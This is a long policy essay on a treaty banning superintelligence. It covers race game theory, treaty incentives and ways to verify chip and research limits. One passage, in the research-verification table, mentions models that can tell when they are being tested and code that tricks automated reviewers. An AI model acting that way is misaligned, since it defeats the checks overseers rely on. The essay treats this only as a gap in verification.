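Critics most often attack the premise about mutual restraint. They describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a simple game to show when that description is correct.

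Suppose two states each choose to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 0. A state that races alone always wins, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning. With probability *p*, the winner loses control of the system it builds, causing a catastrophe in which both states get −90. Otherwise, the winner gets +10 and the loser gets −10.

Racing against a state that holds back is then worth 10(1 − *p*) − 90*p*, or 10 − 100*p*, which is positive only if *p* is below 10%. The table shows one state's payoffs for a value of *p* below 10% and a value above it.

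| What happens | Payoff if *p* = 5% | Payoff if *p* = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| This state races alone | +5 | −10 |
| Both race | −4.5 | −18 |
| Only the other state races | −14 | −26 |

At 5% the critics are right. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, and both end up at −4.5 when mutual restraint would have given them 0. At 20%, racing alone is worse than mutual restraint, so neither state gains by breaking an agreement that the other is keeping. But a state that expects its rival to race still does better by racing too (−18 rather than −26). This is an assurance problem, or stag hunt, in which two governments that both want to stop can end up racing purely because they distrust each other.

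On the same numbers, a state that puts the danger, *p*, above 10% should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival is also holding back is greater than (1 − *p*) ÷ 9*p*. If it puts the danger at 11%, it has to be about 90% sure of its rival. At 20% it needs to be 44% sure, and at 50% only 11%. Leaders who thought the danger was high could therefore accept quite imperfect inspections, while leaders who put it barely above 10% would want near certainty that their rival was complying.

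The 10% threshold comes from assuming that catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%, and if the two are equal, it rises to 50%. The post treats nine as a cautious figure, since the catastrophe probably includes human extinction. One reader objected that leaders may have personal reasons to gamble, because superintelligence might save them from dying of old age. Roussel and colleagues also admit that they treat each country as a single rational actor, although its leaders may care more about the next election.

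According to Scher and colleagues, Dario Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%. With these payoffs, his estimate is at or above the threshold. His company kept building anyway, as the game predicts for a player who expects everyone else to continue.

### What if the race has already started?

Tan argues that the size of the catastrophe stops mattering once a race is under way. In the game, a state facing a rival that is certain to race gets −90*p* by racing and −10(1 − *p*) − 90*p* by holding back. The catastrophe term is the same in both, so racing is better by 10(1 − *p*), and would be by the same amount if −90 were replaced with −9,000.

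This is correct for a state that has given up hope of stopping its rival. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, models the choice states face before the race begins. By Tan's account, it finds that mutual restraint can last when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. The two results are compatible. A summit could succeed only by changing what each government expects the other to do, which would require both to stop at about the same time.

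The cancellation also depends on the assumption that a second project adds no danger. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) tests this with a game in which a state gains 1 from starting recursive self-improvement and each project does expected harm *r* to both states. If two projects do twice the harm of one, starting a project changes a state's payoff by 1 − *r* whatever its rival does. When *r* is between ½ and 1, the result is a prisoner's dilemma. When *r* is above 1, starting is a mistake even if the rival has already started, and a well-informed government would need no treaty to hold back. If a second project adds no harm, because such projects are either all safe or all fatal, an *r* above 1 produces an assurance problem, in which each state does better to hold back only if its rival does.

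Conitzer thinks the truth is probably somewhere in between. He compares the second case to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Each lights candles because the other does, and one lit candle is enough to burn down the house. They would never have started with large candles, but they got used to small ones. Governments and companies may likewise be racing towards superintelligence because they were already competing over much weaker AI, without deciding that this race was worthwhile.

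A real race also lasts long enough for each side to watch the other and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up or pause at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Under simple strategies, the companies race when the risk is low, may either race or show restraint when it is moderate, and show restraint when it is high. Restraint becomes harder if companies can hide their newest systems, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, advance notice of large training runs would help even before the two countries agreed on any limit.

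### When the two sides disagree about the danger

So far both states have held the same estimate of *p*. Suppose instead that one puts it at 20% and the other at 5%. The optimistic state does better by racing, whatever the other does. The worried state can predict this, so it races too, because racing gives it −18 and holding back gives it −26. One confident government is therefore enough to start a race that the other would have preferred to avoid.

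The incentive to race is stronger if each government trusts its own engineers but not its rival's. Suppose each believes that its own system has a 2% chance of escaping control and its rival's has a 30% chance. Each would then value racing alone at +8 and letting the rival race alone at −34, so fear of AI becomes a reason to build it first. Scott Bessent's remark that America's lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models follows this pattern. Officials who want a ban therefore have to persuade a government that its own laboratories could lose control of their systems, a much less welcome message than a warning about foreign laboratories.

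When states differ in strength, the weaker one may have more reason to race. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the states are equally capable, the winner takes all and there is little uncertainty about the technology, each state pauses alongside a pausing rival once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. At about 8.9 times, it pauses even if the rival races. If one state instead has a lead large enough to win an equal contest 88% of the time, it pauses alongside a pausing rival however mild the catastrophe, because it expects to win anyway. The state behind races against a pausing leader until catastrophe is about 3.6 times as bad as victory is good. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports the same tendency in an experimental game.

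These figures overstate the prospects for a prohibition. A state that pauses in this model can still win with a perfectly safe system, so pausing resembles careful development more than a ban. Current politics is also the opposite of what the model predicts, since the leading country rejects international rules and the one behind asks for them, perhaps because American leaders see much less danger than the model assumes.

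### Making restraint conditional

Scott Barrett, an economist at Columbia University, has spent decades on the same problem in environmental treaties. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, starts from the fact that no outside authority can enforce a treaty between sovereign states, so the treaty itself has to make joining and complying worthwhile. This is difficult because a country that stays out still enjoys the cleaner air that the others pay for. In both of Barrett's models, self-enforcing treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource.

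*Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (Barrett, 2016) argues that states find it relatively easy to coordinate but struggle to enforce cooperation. Drafters of a ban therefore need to write rules under which each government wants to do what it expects the others to do. In one respect this is easier for superintelligence than for the environment, because only a few countries could build it soon and a country gains little by leaving restraint to others if a single holdout can cause the catastrophe. As better methods spread, more countries will be able to build it, and the difficulty of enforcement will become more worrying.

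The simplest such rule is a minimum participation clause, which sets how many states must ratify a treaty before it takes effect and can name states that must be among them. In the two-state game, requiring both ratifications removes the outcome each side fears most, holding back alone, and the temptation to let the other side do so. If a state refuses to ratify, the result is a race, because its rival remains free to race. Even at *p* = 5%, a state gets 0 with the treaty and −4.5 without it, so it should ratify.

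But the clause does nothing to prevent cheating. Once the treaty is in force, a state that puts the danger at 5% still gains 5 points by racing in secret. For this reason, *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) insists that a treaty has to enforce both participation and compliance. Leaders who put the danger at 20% have no such temptation, and inspections mainly have to reassure them that other states aren't cheating.

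If a treaty requires ratification by certain named states, any one of them can keep it from entering into force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 but has never entered into force, because several of the 44 states it names have not ratified it. A ban on superintelligence should therefore name as few states as possible, probably only the United States and China.

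### Trade measures and shared benefits

The Montreal Protocol gave countries a reason to join even if they cared little about the ozone layer. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes how it combined hard limits on ozone-destroying chemicals with a ban on trade, and Barrett regards it as a model for climate negotiators. Parties had to stop importing the chemicals from non-parties within a year of the protocol taking effect. As more countries joined, outsiders had a smaller market to sell to, so staying out became less attractive. A non-party could keep trading if it showed it obeyed the same limits. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply and later received money to help them. Every UN member eventually joined.

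An AI treaty could restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to non-members, and purchases of AI services from them. It could also reward members. Scher and colleagues suggest offering them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Article 7 of Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would commit parties to work on sharing the benefits of safe AI worldwide. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites as a precedent the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose preamble affirms that peaceful nuclear technology should be available to all parties.

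Both tools change the 10% threshold. Suppose trade measures take 5 points from a racing state, whether or not its project succeeds, and the benefits of membership are worth 3 points.

| Tools in the treaty | Racing alone pays only if *p* is below |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Benefits for members | 7% |
| Trade measures | 5% |
| Both | 2% |

A promise to share the gains from any superintelligence built after the ban ended would also help, because it would make coming second less frightening. If the loser of a race expected a payoff of −30 instead of −10, a state that put the danger at 20% would have to be 62% sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself, up from 44%. Tan also recommends sharing the gains, because it weakens the motive to be first. The promise would have to hold even after one country became able to ignore it, so the other countries would want a stronger guarantee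 than a signature, such as joint control of the hardware.

Barrett (2008) warns that powerful trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. Governments may not carry out a threat that would hurt their own economies, and countries outside the treaty may see the restrictions as bullying. This problem is more serious for AI than it was for protecting the ozone layer, because chemical companies could sell substitutes for the banned products and their industry was tiny compared with AI. Treaty members could credibly threaten to cut off trade with a small country that hosted a forbidden project, but they would have great difficulty cutting off trade with the United States.

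### The nuclear ban treaty as a test

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, is an example of states banning a technology without the countries that lead in it. allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026) counts 75 parties and 26 further signatories, together a majority of the world's countries. South Africa, which dismantled its own nuclear weapons, presided over the treaty's first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026.

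The nuclear-armed states have stayed out of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and so have the NATO members and Japan, because they rely on American nuclear protection. Most of the countries that joined had already renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so joining required few of them to give anything up. More than 12,000 warheads remain, and the president of the UN General Assembly said the global stockpile would probably grow.

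The treaty banning nuclear weapons has had some effect, but so far it has not led any nuclear-armed state to disarm. Its parties adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus at a conference, and agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). They put off creating a trust fund to pay for it. Supporters hope the treaty will gradually make nuclear weapons less respectable.

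A superintelligence ban without the leading builders would probably achieve even less than the nuclear ban, which can at least help people already harmed by nuclear weapons. But members of a superintelligence ban could have one advantage, because some middle powers make equipment that the leading countries need.

### Whether middle powers could force the issue

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* summarises a plan to use that advantage, which researchers at ControlAI and the AI company Conjecture set out in 2025. Middle powers would sign an agreement that took effect once its members had at least 20% of both the world's economic output and its population, so no signatory would have to confront a superpower before then. Once it took effect, members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and stop buying AI services from them.

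Penalties would grow as an outsider's research became more dangerous, from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, a broad embargo and complete economic isolation. All members would impose each penalty together, so that a superpower could not single one out for retaliation. In extreme cases, members would claim a right of self-defence. The hope behind the plan is that one superpower would eventually join to gain an advantage over the other, which would then face a hostile world alone.

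The population requirement would be hard to meet. The 20 states that signed the Call for Control have roughly 15% of the world's output but only about 6% of its people. Adding India alone would take the group past 20% of the world's population and close to the output requirement. But India would have to give up access to American AI services for a ban it has not endorsed.

Without Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese factories, American companies could not get enough advanced chips to keep expanding at their present pace. But an embargo would leave them with the chips they already have, and Washington could retaliate. The Dutch manufacturer, ASML, makes a crucial part of its most advanced machines in California, and Taiwan depends on American support against China. China already cannot buy those machines and is developing its own chips, so an embargo would initially hurt the United States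 more than China, and American officials would see it as help for their rival.

Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, calls the plan "admirably honest" about what a ban would take, and uses it as evidence that middle powers cannot bring one about. He argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that no American government will let other countries dictate its AI policy, that any member could profit by deserting the coalition, and that using the supply chain as a weapon would be "economically suicidal". The risk of desertion is the most damaging objection. The United States could offer the Netherlands or Japan a generous private deal, and each would wonder whether the other had already accepted. Joint penalties spread the cost of retaliation, but a country could still gain by leaving first.

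Middle powers also have other strategies. Chatham House, a London think tank, describes one in which a country commits itself to a single superpower in return for guaranteed access, security and lower costs. The ControlAI and Conjecture plan calls this the "Vassal's Wager", since the country has to hope that its patron keeps control of superintelligence and respects its allies afterwards. Forethought proposes that middle powers use their leverage to secure access to frontier AI, and later to insist that any superintelligence refuse to crush them. These strategies require less than a ban and bring benefits sooner, so many governments will find them more attractive, but they offer no protection if the superpower loses control.

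The plan acknowledges that economic isolation may not stop a superpower that believes it is close to total victory. Middle powers would therefore have to act while superintelligence still seemed distant, when their voters would see the least reason to pay for an embargo.

Middle powers probably cannot force the United States and China to accept a ban, but they could take smaller steps, such as selling chip-making equipment only to buyers who agree to report where the resulting chips go. This would be a much smaller sacrifice than an embargo, and the reports would give inspectors under a later treaty some of the records they would need. Browne's suggestion that Britain ban superintelligence at home and then recruit other countries is similarly manageable. Neither step would stop the leading laboratories, but both would make it easier for Washington and Beijing to agree if their leaders came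 to believe that the dangers of superintelligence outweighed its potential benefits.

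## How compliance could be checked

In the two-state game, a government has to be between 11% and about 90% sure of its rival's restraint before it holds back, depending on how dangerous it thinks superintelligence is. Verification, which is how parties check that others keep the agreement, has to provide that confidence. The prospects are better for verifying hardware than research, because AI chips come from a few factories and use a great deal of electricity, whereas a new training method may begin as an idea and a few small experiments.

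Hardware inspectors would have to find existing chips, track new ones, move large clusters into monitored sites, and distinguish permitted uses from forbidden training. Some of the tools they would need are already in use, mostly in other industries.

| Step | Works now | Prototype or early research | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find existing chips | Sales records, satellite images, intelligence work | Software that spots data centres in satellite images | International searches for undeclared clusters |
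| Track new chips | Export paperwork, site visits | Location checks based on signal delay | A worldwide chip register, random recalls |
| Bring clusters into monitored sites | Cameras, seals and resident inspectors in the nuclear industry | – | Compulsory consolidation of AI chips |
| Check how chips are used | Inspectors on site, switching chips off | Re-running declared work, analysing power and network traffic | Tamper-proof meters inside chips |

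### Finding the chips that already exist

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examined eight proposals for controlling AI hardware and concluded that the search for hidden chips is the step most likely to fail. Sales records are a good starting point for that search. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes about 1.1 million of the rest to China, and the others belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Knowing who owns the chips is not enough to locate them, however. Epoch AI has located the data centres that house about 15% of the total, though it looked only for large ones.

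Governments could account for more chips than a research group could, because they can compel sellers to hand over records and owners to declare their chips. They would still miss smuggled chips. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

Satellites can find large sites without anyone's permission. A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and fits into a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, but its cooling equipment would look unusual on a building that small. A cluster of 1,000 uses the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software that searches satellite images for data centres recognised every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Four sites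 are too few to show that small clusters are undetectable, and intelligence agencies may have better methods.

Electricity records are better at revealing large data centres than small clusters of chips. By one estimate, the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. A cluster of 100 H100s is harder to find because it uses about as much power as a medium-sized business, and there are millions of such businesses.

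All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a state could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A site at the top of that range would need about 130 megawatts, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). A government could therefore power a secret data centre without connecting it to the grid. Scher and colleagues would send inspectors to other heavy users of electricity, such as aluminium smelters, to check that nobody had converted them into data centres.

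Inspectors also have to look beyond the sites a government declares. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recounts how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) used to concentrate on declared facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. The IAEA now considers everything it can learn about a country's nuclear activities.

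The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives governments 120 days to find and register every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. Under the timeline in its appendix, however, governments would find clusters above 10,000 on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those of about 100 by the hundredth, but the smallest ones only in the second year. Governments would therefore have to accept that the register would be missing some clusters above the treaty's threshold for most of the first two years.

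### Tracking new chips

New chips are easier to track because so few factories make them. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) estimated that about three factories produce all the main processors for AI chips, though he called the number speculative. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory that these chips also need. Inspectors at those factories could record each chip's serial number and track the chip until someone installed it at a monitored site. Under the draft treaty, a factory that inspectors could not track would have to stop making AI chips.

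The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles provides a precedent. For thirteen years, it let inspectors wait outside former missile factories, weigh departing vehicles and in some cases X-ray them. A similar arrangement for chips would have to cover China's growing domestic industry as well as TSMC.

Once chips leave the factory, paperwork checks are cheap, but forged documents can easily defeat them. Avellar and Grunewald rate site visits as highly effective, but these can also fail. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with smuggling chips to China. According to the indictment, the smugglers showed inspectors non-working replica servers bearing the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers, and one of the accused pretended to be an assistant from a local law firm. Inspectors should therefore switch machines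 on as well as read their labels.

A cheaper method is to recall chips at random. An authority would choose serial numbers from a register and give the owners a day or two to send those chips to a nearby embassy. If a fraction *f* of an owner's chips is missing, the chance that *n* requests include at least one missing chip is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With 5% missing, 60 requests would catch the owner about 95% of the time. With 1% missing, it would take about 300 requests for the same chance. Nobody uses this method for AI chips yet, and it would not detect chips that were never registered.

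Location checks based on signal delay are closer to use. A trusted server sends a message to a chip, which replies using a built-in cryptographic key that proves its identity. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within five milliseconds means that the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away. A slow reply proves little, because the owner could have sent the signal on a detour. Engineers have built a rudimentary version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own for newer chips. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a worldwide server network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, a tiny sum for this industry. But the method does not work while chips are in transit or storage, and someone who took over one of the trusted servers could fake the results.

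The US Congress may soon require exporters of advanced chips to use a mechanism that verifies the chips' location, under the Chip Security Act. A House committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026, and in November negotiators were considering it for the annual defence bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called such requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia representatives privately told him the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), but the company has not confirmed this. The bill lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including inspections. Rehman, a self-described non-expert, objects in the post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that these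 inspections are only "periodic". Owners who know when inspectors are coming can move chips beforehand.

Avellar and Grunewald expect export controls to test methods that an international agreement could use later. The technology would carry over, but the politics would be very different. The United States now checks whether other countries have its chips. Under a treaty, China would also check what American companies do with their chips.

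### Bringing clusters into monitored sites

Once inspectors have found the chips, the draft treaty would require every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared facility, perhaps within 12 hours' travel of an international airport. Large data centres could stay where they are, under their current owners. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move them into a larger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments would update the register every 90 days and announce transfers 14 days in advance. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so that nobody could report chips as scrap and then repair them.

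The equipment for watching such sites already exists. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities with about 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. In the United States, government inspectors work permanently at every commercial nuclear power plant. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that data centres usually have security cameras too. However, inspectors would need cameras that the owner could not tamper with, and they would also have to check the building for hidden rooms. Compulsory consolidation of AI chips has been proposed, but no country has tried it.

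A major advantage of consolidating chips is that inspectors who cannot tell what the chips in a building are doing can have the power cut off and then watch that the chips stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this fallback reliable even if every more sophisticated method fails. A shutdown would be expensive, because people and companies would lose the services those chips provided.

### Telling permitted use from forbidden training

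Data centres use the same chips to train new models and to run existing ones (inference). A treaty that allowed existing models to keep running would need a way to distinguish training from inference, preferably without letting inspectors read customers' data.

One method is to slow the connections between groups of chips. During training, the groups repeatedly send each other updates to the whole model. For a model with 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), each stored in 16 bits, an update contains 1.6 × 10¹² bits. A connection of 25 gigabits a second would take 64 seconds to carry it, so 100,000 updates would take 74 days. Inference requires much less communication between groups, because the connections mostly carry questions and answers. But developers are learning to train with fewer exchanges. If the groups exchanged updates only once every hundred steps, the transfers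 would take about 18 hours.

Inspectors could also ask the owner to declare each job, then rerun small, randomly chosen parts of it on other chips. If the results match, the declaration is probably true. To know that the owner has declared every job, they would need an independent record of the data centre's activity. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes taking this record at the connection between the data centre and the outside world, so that neither side would have to trust a processor that the other might have tampered with.

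Meters inside the chips could give the most detailed account of how they are used. In one design, a second processor in a tamper-proof case monitors every instruction and counts the operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes such meters as the most technically ambitious form of monitoring, but expects chip registers to be feasible soon. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that chips secure enough to withstand a competent state would take two to five years to develop, and in 2025 they knew of no significant progress since. A treaty that took effect soon would therefore have to begin with inspectors at the data centres.

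### The limit of 16 chips

The draft treaty would allow groups of up to 16 H100-equivalents to stay outside monitored sites, on the theory that they are too slow to do much harm. The time a training run takes is the total number of operations divided by the number the chips perform each second. That rate is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip and by utilisation, the share of that speed achieved in practice. At full speed, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them at 40% utilisation perform 16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵.

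They would therefore need about 18 days to reach 10²² operations, the level at which monitoring becomes compulsory, and about five years to reach the forbidden level of 10²⁴. Few people would wait that long for a model that would be out of date by the time they finished it.

| H100s | Time to 10²² operations | Time to 10²⁴ operations | What an unconcealed site looks like from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
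| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | An ordinary building |
| 100 | 3 days | 10 months | A shipping container with ordinary cooling units |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 1 month | A building with a hospital's cooling system |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | A small building with a large cooling plant |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | A major industrial site |

Lower-precision arithmetic weakens the limit. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, which cuts the five years to two and a half. With 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, which Scher and colleagues assume, the time falls to two years. Their definition of an H100-equivalent multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits it works with, so a newer chip could run four times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers without counting as more hardware. If developers could train well at 4-bit precision, 16 H100-equivalents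 would reach 10²⁴ operations in about 15 months.

Hidden chips are a more serious problem. A secret cluster of 1,000 H100s could finish a forbidden training run in a month, and satellites might not detect it. Even 100 chips would need less than a year. The treaty would be least reliable for clusters of about 100 to 1,000 chips, which are large enough to complete a forbidden run fairly quickly but small enough to hide.

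A group could also spread its training over many sites. Ten sites with 16 chips each would need six months to reach 10²⁴ operations, or a year if slow connections wasted half of their computing power. The draft would make this illegal, because it treats chips that work together over a network as one cluster wherever they are. It also forbids research on this kind of training. But each site would look lawful to visiting inspectors, so they would have to discover the connection between the sites.

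A project could also start from an existing model, since many powerful ones are free to download. The draft limits further training of models that predate the treaty to 10²³ operations. Sixteen H100s would reach that limit in about six months, so a small group could break this rule with hardware it was allowed to keep at home.

Governments could lower the limit to eight chips, which Scher and colleagues suggest might become necessary, but they would then have even more small clusters to find. They could also permit more training, as Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposes in one of the plans that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. His plan forbids training only above 10²⁷ operations and starts to regulate clusters at about 1,000 H100s. A cluster of that size would take 79 years to reach the forbidden level. Such a limit would be much easier to enforce, but it would allow companies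 to train models with more than ten times the compute Anthropic used for most of its 2026 releases.

### Checking a ban on research

Compute limits will eventually fail if AI methods keep improving, so the draft treaty also restricts research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to support these restrictions, though Scher is uncertain how well countries could verify compliance.

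Research is hard to monitor mainly because it needs so few chips. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of these innovations with less computing power than eight H100s provide. The draft treaty would let anyone own twice that much without monitoring, and Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster of this size.

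Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers have to test them in larger experiments, which are easier for inspectors to detect. It also helps inspectors that few people can do this research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and tens of thousands of people worldwide may have the relevant skills. Governments could keep in touch with most of them, ask where they work and interview them about what they are doing.

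Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the best ways to uncover secret projects. Many AI researchers worry about superintelligence, and a treaty could make it easier for them to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial crimes 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Whistleblowers from authoritarian countries would also need asylum for their families. Interviews are cheap and have been used in chemical weapons inspections, but people can lie, and scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening.

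Companies working close to the forbidden area would have to declare themselves and accept closer supervision. Scher says the methods for this also have gaps.

| Method | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Statements signed by several employees | Breaches at a mostly law-abiding company | Deliberate deception by a highly competent one |
| Advance registration of research plans | Accidental breaches | Projects that nobody registers |
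| Automated review of a company's code | Forbidden experiments | Code that never reaches the reviewer, or that tricks it |
| Review of training on monitored chips | New methods that came from forbidden research | Methods that a project both develops and uses in secret |
| Review of training data | Use of forbidden kinds of data | Subtle improvements in quality |
| Tests of new models | Unexplained gains in ability | Secret models, and models that can tell when someone is testing them |

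Reviewing training runs on monitored chips is especially useful. A secret team might discover a better method using eight chips, but it would want a large cluster to get the full benefit, and the largest clusters would be supervised. Inspectors there could reject any training run that used an unfamiliar method. The team would then have to use its discovery on hidden hardware, so searching for hidden chips also helps to limit the use of secret research.

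Much would also depend on people obeying the law. Scher guesses that criminal penalties and social stigma would reduce effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. The estimate would probably be too optimistic for a country whose government secretly wanted the research to continue, because researchers there would have nothing to fear from the police and might consider the work their patriotic duty.

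A government could also abuse interviews, search warrants and software that monitors employees to harass its critics or stop legitimate science. Whistleblower programmes carry much less of this risk than permanent surveillance of researchers' computers, which is another reason to start with them.

### When AI agents do the research

Most of these methods depend on people, who talk, change jobs and sometimes have second thoughts. For now, a secret project needs experts as well as chips. Once AI agents can do research well, it may need only chips and a copy of a capable model, leaving many fewer people who could reveal it.

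METR estimates that AI already speeds up research at Anthropic, so inspectors would have to check what existing models were being used for as well as prevent new training.

The simplest way to check compliance is to have software screen people's instructions to AI models, and the models' answers, for signs of forbidden research. AI companies already use such screening to detect attempts to build weapons. But users can disguise a research task as ordinary programming, and a company would struggle to prove to foreign inspectors that it screened everything. Running AI models also requires relatively few chips, so the method would give high confidence only if almost every relevant cluster were supervised.

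Inspectors could instead allow chips to run only approved models. They would have to be sure that an approved model could not do AI research, and nobody can yet put a reliable upper limit on what a model can do. The technology is also doubtful, since film and music companies have long used similar cryptographic locks to prevent unauthorised copying, with poor results. Scher suggests limiting the share of computer code in the training data of new models, perhaps to 5%, to make them worse at research, but this would not affect models that people have already downloaded.

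Research by AI agents in a monitored data centre might be easier to check than research by people, because an inspector can record everything an agent does without violating anyone's privacy, at least if the agent is not handling personal data. But research by agents in a hidden data centre would be harder to detect than research by people. A treaty would be much easier to verify if it were signed before models can do most AI research on their own.

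### What else inspectors would learn

Inspections thorough enough to expose cheating may also expose secrets. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this trade-off is the main obstacle to arms control. A state has to reveal enough to convince its rival that it is complying, but not so much that the rival could use the information against it. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, both states keep arming even though they would prefer an agreement. Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in the Cold War, in the great powers' arms races between the world wars and in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War.

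Inspection of AI would reveal several kinds of secrets. A register of data centres would also give attackers a list of targets, and consolidation would put more chips at each one. Inspectors who examined training code could take valuable methods home. Under the draft treaty, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve every training run above 10²² operations after getting access to all of its code and data. Each country's inspectors would thus see how the other's companies train their models. Many data centres also do work for armed forces and intelligence agencies, which would not want any foreign visitors.

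Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information. Their draft forbids inspectors to take data away and allows more automated checks at sensitive sites. Other methods are designed to reveal less. Software that reviews code could report only whether it had found a breach, and a device at a data centre's outside connection could record traffic in a form that inspectors could check but not read. Such methods make an agreement more likely because they provide more assurance for each secret a country gives up. Most still need several years of development.

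A treaty could also help by making some secrets less valuable. If nobody may train a larger model, knowing how to train one brings less immediate advantage. But the information would still be very useful to a country that planned to leave the treaty, so companies and governments would keep protecting it.

Leaders who take the danger very seriously can refrain from building superintelligence without being certain that their rival is doing the same, so they can accept checks that involve little inspection of military data centres. Less worried leaders would insist on inspecting those centres and would probably get no agreement. Evidence that persuaded both governments of the danger could therefore help them agree on verification as much as better monitoring equipment would.

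### Lessons from chemical and biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons but provided for no inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, by contrast, has some of the most detailed inspection rules of any arms treaty.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Biological Weapons Convention | Draft by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Compulsory | Voluntary in law | Compulsory register of chip clusters |
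| Routine inspections | Yes, including private industry | None | Continuous monitoring of declared sites |
| Short-notice inspections | At any site, unless three-quarters of the Executive Council votes against | None | Access within 24 hours, if the whole Executive Council agrees |

Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention had to declare their chemical weapons and the factories that had made them. They declared 97 factories, and inspectors have since confirmed that most of these were destroyed. Inspectors also visit chemical companies that handle dangerous substances for peaceful purposes. During a visit, a government may cover sensitive equipment or limit access to some rooms, but it must then make a reasonable effort to show in another way that it is complying.

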